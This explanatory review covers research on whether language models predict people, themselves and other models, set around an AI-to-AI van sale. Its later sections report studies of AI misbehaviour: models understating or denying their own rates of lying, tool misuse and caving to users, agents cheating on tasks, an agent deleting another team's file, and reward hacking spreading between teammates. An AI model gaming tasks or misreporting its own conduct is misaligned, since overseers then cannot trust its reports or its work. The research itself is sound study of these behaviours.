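All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o mini, preferred the sure amount when the options were equal, as cautious people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. One reasoned that it should gamble, but declined because the user wanted it to act afraid. Bini and Jin (2026), however, found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

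These experiments tested what the models themselves would choose, while Liu and colleagues' main task tested their predictions of what people would choose. A recent model that predicts people's choices from its own should still overestimate how rational people are. But it may have learned from its training data how people gamble, and could use that instead. We therefore don't yet know whether 2026 models' predictions still have this bias, and finding out would require repeating the prediction task with them.

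### Does the process have to match?

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted to almost any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't. Both are good objections to treating Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but they matter less for prediction. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful although it doesn't simulate how proteins fold.

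A model with the wrong process may predict people well only in situations like those it learned from. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The participant has to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur predicted people less accurately than a specialist model did. When it took the test alone, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

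*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI agents designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories to explain the results. The theories were then tested on ten human experiments that the agents had not used, and the paper reports that such theories can generalise to people. Some of what Centaur has learned must therefore hold outside its training data.

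Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested the process more directly by having 12 language models choose between standard and premium products. According to the theory they used, a shopper who sees a jar of jam as a treat cares more about quality and less about price than one who is restocking the cupboard. Every model chose the premium product more often when the description suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often.

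Sun and colleagues also varied price and quality separately for ten of the models. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both predicted changes, more weight on quality and less on price, while 62 per cent showed one of them and 12 per cent showed the reverse of both. Sun and colleagues based their predictions about people on theory and earlier research, and did not give people the same questions. If the theory is right, a shop could use one of these models to predict correctly that customers buying a treat will choose the expensive jam, but still misjudge how many will switch if its price doubles.

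A model can match people's behaviour without matching the process behind it. Maia, for example, predicts people's chess moves without looking ahead. A model that used the same process as people would keep matching them in new situations, but training in varied situations can also help, as it did for the agents that cooked with strangers in unfamiliar kitchens.

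## How well language models predict themselves and one another

Suppose language models handle both sides of the van sale. The seller's model might be an exact copy of the buyer's, a sibling from the same company or a rival company's product. Researchers can pick pairs of models with almost any degree of similarity, which they can't do with people. They can also ask a model the same question many times and change its behaviour with further training. This lets them measure how much better a model predicts its counterparty when the two are alike. They can also test for privileged access, which is information an agent has about itself that an outsider with the same record of its behaviour lacks. If models have privileged access, the seller should give a lot of weight to the buyer's statements about what it will do.

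### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, they gave a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of what it would write next. They then gave the model the unfinished sentence alone and compared its continuation with the prediction. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the rest of the question and complete the sentence. They also asked whether the next number in a sequence would be even, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

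At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On new sets of prompts, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

Any model could learn from those examples, so the improvement alone doesn't show privileged access. The researchers therefore compared self-prediction with cross-prediction, in which a second model trains on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other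 model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. Nor can a shortage of examples, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent as the number of training examples grew. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

A model's self-predictions also shifted when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where this changed its answers, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

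Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the layers of its network. On their account, within a single pass, earlier layers compute that the next word would be "Fuji" and later layers extract the "u". Goldman's two conditions for a correct prediction are easiest to meet when a system predicts itself.

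Self-simulation would also explain where the method fails. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response. Each word of a review depends on the words before it, so a model probably can't work out the whole review in one pass. It could draft the review and then read it, but anyone else with access to the model could do the same. Binder and colleagues accept that this leaves their tasks with no practical use.

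Models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared in one test with short answers. When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may abandon a correct answer to please them. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether Llama would. Presumably GPT-4o could learn from the record when Llama gives way. Training in self-prediction also didn't clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, which two copies haggling over a van would need.

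### How much similarity helps

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so they are a poor test of whether a model knows more about itself than a near-twin would. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They ranked the pairs by how similar they expected the models to be:

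1. a model paired with itself
2. two models trained in the same way from different random starting values, called seeds
3. a base model and the version trained to follow instructions
4. other models from the same family
5. models from different families

They tested grammar first. Take the sentences "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A language model assigns a probability to each, and the difference shows which one it favours and how strongly:

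ΔDirect = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer, which they call ΔMeta. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities. If A has privileged access, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model.

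One study focused on 294 pairs of sentences on which language models disagreed. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of a version trained from a different random seed, an instruction-trained version or another member of its family. The match was significantly worse only with models from other families, by about 0.03.

Song and colleagues also measured similarity directly, as the correlation between two models' probabilities. The more similar the models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. Once they had allowed for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities, if anything, slightly less well than expected. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text, using text from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The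 result was the same.

This supports the idea that a similar mind is a good model of another mind, and suggests that an identical one is no better. But the effect of similarity was small, and all the correlations were 0.25 or less, even within a single model. The questions also asked about English, not about what the model itself would write. A model could answer them from its knowledge of grammar, much as Stich could predict Nichols's sum by doing the arithmetic. The experiment shows that such answers carry no special information about the model that gives them, but it doesn't test whether asking a model directly what it would write would reveal more.

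Song and colleagues object that Binder's models needed special training to show any advantage, and that nobody controlled for how similar the models were. The second objection is more serious. Binder and colleagues didn't test a seed variant of Llama trained on the same 30,000 examples, which might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. If so, a seller in the van sale who has such a variant of the buyer's model might do as well with it as with the buyer's own forecast.

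### What a model's statements about itself are worth

For a seller dealing with an AI buyer, predicting whether the buyer will lie is more useful than predicting which letter it will write next. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models' statements about this kind of behaviour, using nine evaluations of things such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users. They tested twelve models from six companies, counting three frontier models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

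Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to users, the conditions are exam subjects. The model answers 20 questions in each subject, a user then insists that a different answer is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. A predictor estimates this rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the estimates don't help identify the subjects in which the model gives in more often. The table gives the average scores over all models and evaluations.

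| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Same description, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's record in other conditions, read by the model | 0.19 |
| Same record, read by an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Same questions, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
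| Same questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Model's behaviour in similar invented scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' average behaviour | 0.53 |

More information made the models' statements more accurate, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance). The average of other models' answers about themselves was more accurate still, though averaging removes some of the noise. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by matching each model's answers against one model's behaviour at a time. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

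Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing a typical AI assistant, which they had probably learned about from text. This is compatible with the persona selection model, since a character can have a reputation without knowing how it will behave. The frontier models' statements about themselves weren't significantly more accurate than the smaller models'.

The score of 0.14 for invented scenarios suggests a limit of emulation in general. The researchers ran the counterparty itself, so the process was identical, but in situations that another model had written to resemble the real ones. Even when that other model had seen the exact test questions, the score was only 0.11. The method worked well in just one evaluation, which tests for blackmail and similar acts, where it scored 0.56. A seller with a perfect copy of the buyer's model may therefore still predict it badly if the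 simulated sale differs from the real one in ways that affect the model's behavior.

### How high a score could be

None of these scores could have reached 1, because the measured rates are uncertain. A model that can answer 70 per cent of all chemistry questions will often get 60 or 80 per cent of a particular 20 right. Predictions based on the true rate for every subject would still miss the measured rates by about that much. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the correlation such predictions would reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out cases with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise would have hidden the differences between conditions. Models that saw the exact questions typically reached 27 per cent of the ceiling when predicting themselves, while using other models' average behaviour as the prediction reached 69 per cent.

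The ceiling also helps to show how much there was to know about each model in particular. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the ceiling, the model-specific share of the measurable variation is

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

For example, the share is 0.56 when *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9. For general knowledge, the share was only about 0.04, because all the models scored low on the same subjects. Tests of general knowledge could therefore hardly reveal a model's self-knowledge, even if it had a lot.

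At the other extreme, the share was about 0.97 in an evaluation where the model works for an airline and a customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids. Privileged access would have been most valuable here, because other models' average behaviour did not help predict a model's own (the correlation was −0.09). Models that saw how each conversation began predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.11, while the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it with a correlation of 0.24. These figures are rough, since each model had only seven conditions and a long conversation is hard to predict from its opening, but they show no sign of privileged access.

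### Flattery and the outside analyst

Asking models about themselves rather than AI agents in general did make their predictions more favorable. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On general knowledge, where a high score is good, they put their own rate higher. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that averaged 42 points below their measured rates.

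If a model understated its misbehavior by the same amount in every condition, its predictions could still correlate with its behavior, because the order of the conditions wouldn't change. But some models denied that they would misbehave at all. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject, so its answers didn't rank the conditions. Asking which of two situations would be more likely to make the model misbehave worked better, with a correlation of 0.22, perhaps because the model didn't have to say how often it would misbehave. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique designed to let people admit to things without saying which ones, but it didn't help. They can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

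The outside analyst in the table was another model, Claude Sonnet 4. It was given the identity of the model it was judging and the same record of past behaviour, and its predictions scored 0.28, against 0.19 for the model's own. Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that the useful information is in the record, available to any reader. In a further test, models predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's. The analyst also had no reason to make the model look good. Its lead was largest for lying under pressure (0.66 against 0.21) and small for a form of cheating in exams (0.48 against 0.44). Some of the lead may reflect the analyst's greater skill, since several of the models were smaller.

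Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to predict their own behaviour, following Binder's approach. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. They didn't get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report its next word because it computes that word in the same pass. A tendency to lie in 10 per cent of negotiations isn't present in any single pass, so training can at best give the model a fact about that tendency to recall.

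### Why studies of privileged access disagree

Another study from 2026 found that models do know something about themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions and explain them. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and gives its reasons. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, who differs in at most two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The benefit of the explanation is

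(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The benefit is the share of errors that the explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent is a benefit of 20 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the benefit ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the benefit was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanation and 31.7 per cent with an outsider's. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation.

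An explanation can also make predictions worse. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to its explanation.

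Other research tests whether a model has privileged access to its own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that text in capital letters produces in Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and inserted the pattern while asking whether it noticed one. The model reported an injected thought and linked it to shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

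In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models in such tests detect only that something is odd. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without injecting anything into its internal activity. Four open models often still reported an injection. The researchers couldn't repeat the original experiment because outsiders don't have the necessary access to Claude's internal activity. They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, because the labels mostly followed the meaning of the text.

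| Study | What the model had to do | What the comparison was | Advantage for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict a property of one short answer, after training | Other models trained on the same examples | Yes, 13 to 17 points between Llama and GPT-4o |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain one decision | Explanations from other families | Yes, 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Predict its rates of behaviour in many situations | A question about AI in general, and other models | None worth relying on |
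| Lindsey | Notice a change to its internal activity | Trials with no change | Sometimes |
| Singh and colleagues | Tell such a change from an odd prompt | Trials with an odd prompt | No reliable one |

The studies of behaviour differ mainly in what the model has to predict. Models had an advantage over outsiders when the task concerned a single answer that they could work out or had just worked out, but not when they had to describe a tendency across many situations. The choice of outsider may matter too. Both positive results about behaviour compare a model with models from other families, and similarity alone might explain an advantage of a few points. To rule this out, someone would have to repeat Mayne's test with explanations from a seed variant. Similarity can't explain why Blandfort and Pawar found no advantage, though, because their outsiders were also quite different models.

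The tests of internal activity measure something other than self-prediction. A purchasing model might notice that someone had tampered with its activity and still not know how much it would pay for a van. Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard than prediction requires. They accept that Binder's models meet the condition of privileged access, but they want evidence that a model represents its own states as states. A model can simulate its next word without doing that, and the simulation can be enough for a seller who wants a forecast.

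Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a more practical standard. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that judges itself by its own output to a patient reading a thermometer that someone else has used on them. In their experiment, four models were asked whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. Whatever the setting was, they nearly always said high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a factual one. The models judged their own temperature no better than one another's, but none did better than chance, so the comparison shows little.

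Training may still make models' accounts of their particular decisions more useful. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd mistakes that models make on real users' prompts. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries when two of its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to predict whether changes like this would alter their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the improvement involves privileged access.

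Researchers also gave an outside predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none made the predictor more accurate. The tools often detected both a mistake and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but their output almost never linked the two as cause and effect. This is evidence against using inspection in place of emulation, at least with these tools and for everyday mistakes. However, similar tools have helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

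### Which situations, and how often

Other models' average behaviour was the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but the study's scores measure only how well a predictor identifies which situations bring out more of a behaviour. For example, one model might lie in 1, 2 and 3 per cent of negotiations over bicycles, cars and vans, and another in 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The correlation between their rates is 1, so either model's rates show where the other will lie most. But someone who used the second model's rates to predict the first's would overestimate them twentyfold.

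Real models differ by even more than this. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and the agents attempt each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, almost 80 times as often.

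Knowing which company made a model only sometimes helps to estimate how often it cheats. Gray Swan measured cheating in 0.8 and 1.1 per cent of runs for two versions of GPT-6.2. But two Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent of runs, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same company. A statement from the buyer's model that it never cheats would be nearly true if the model were GPT-6.2 Astra and very wrong if it were Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seller can't reliably tell from the statement which kind of model produced it, and so needs that model's own record.

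A seller can combine the buyer's own record with the behaviour of other models. Suppose other models cheat in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of three kinds of deal, an average of 20 per cent, and the buyer's record shows that it cheats in 2 per cent of deals overall. The seller could divide each of the other models' rates by ten and expect the buyer to cheat in 1, 2 and 3 per cent. This assumes that the buyer cheats more often in the same kinds of deal as other models do. The assumption was good in Blandfort and Pawar's exam-cheating evaluation, where the correlation with other models' average behaviour was 0.89, but it would have failed in the airline evaluation.

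How often a model cheats also depends on what it sees its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when there were no submissions to see yet, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, including kinds of agent that rarely cheated alone. On new problems, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents went on to cheat.

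Vaid also linked agents into networks of 256, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the buyer's model has always shopped alone and now shares notes with other purchasing agents, the seller should find out whether those agents have been cheating before relying on the model's clean record.
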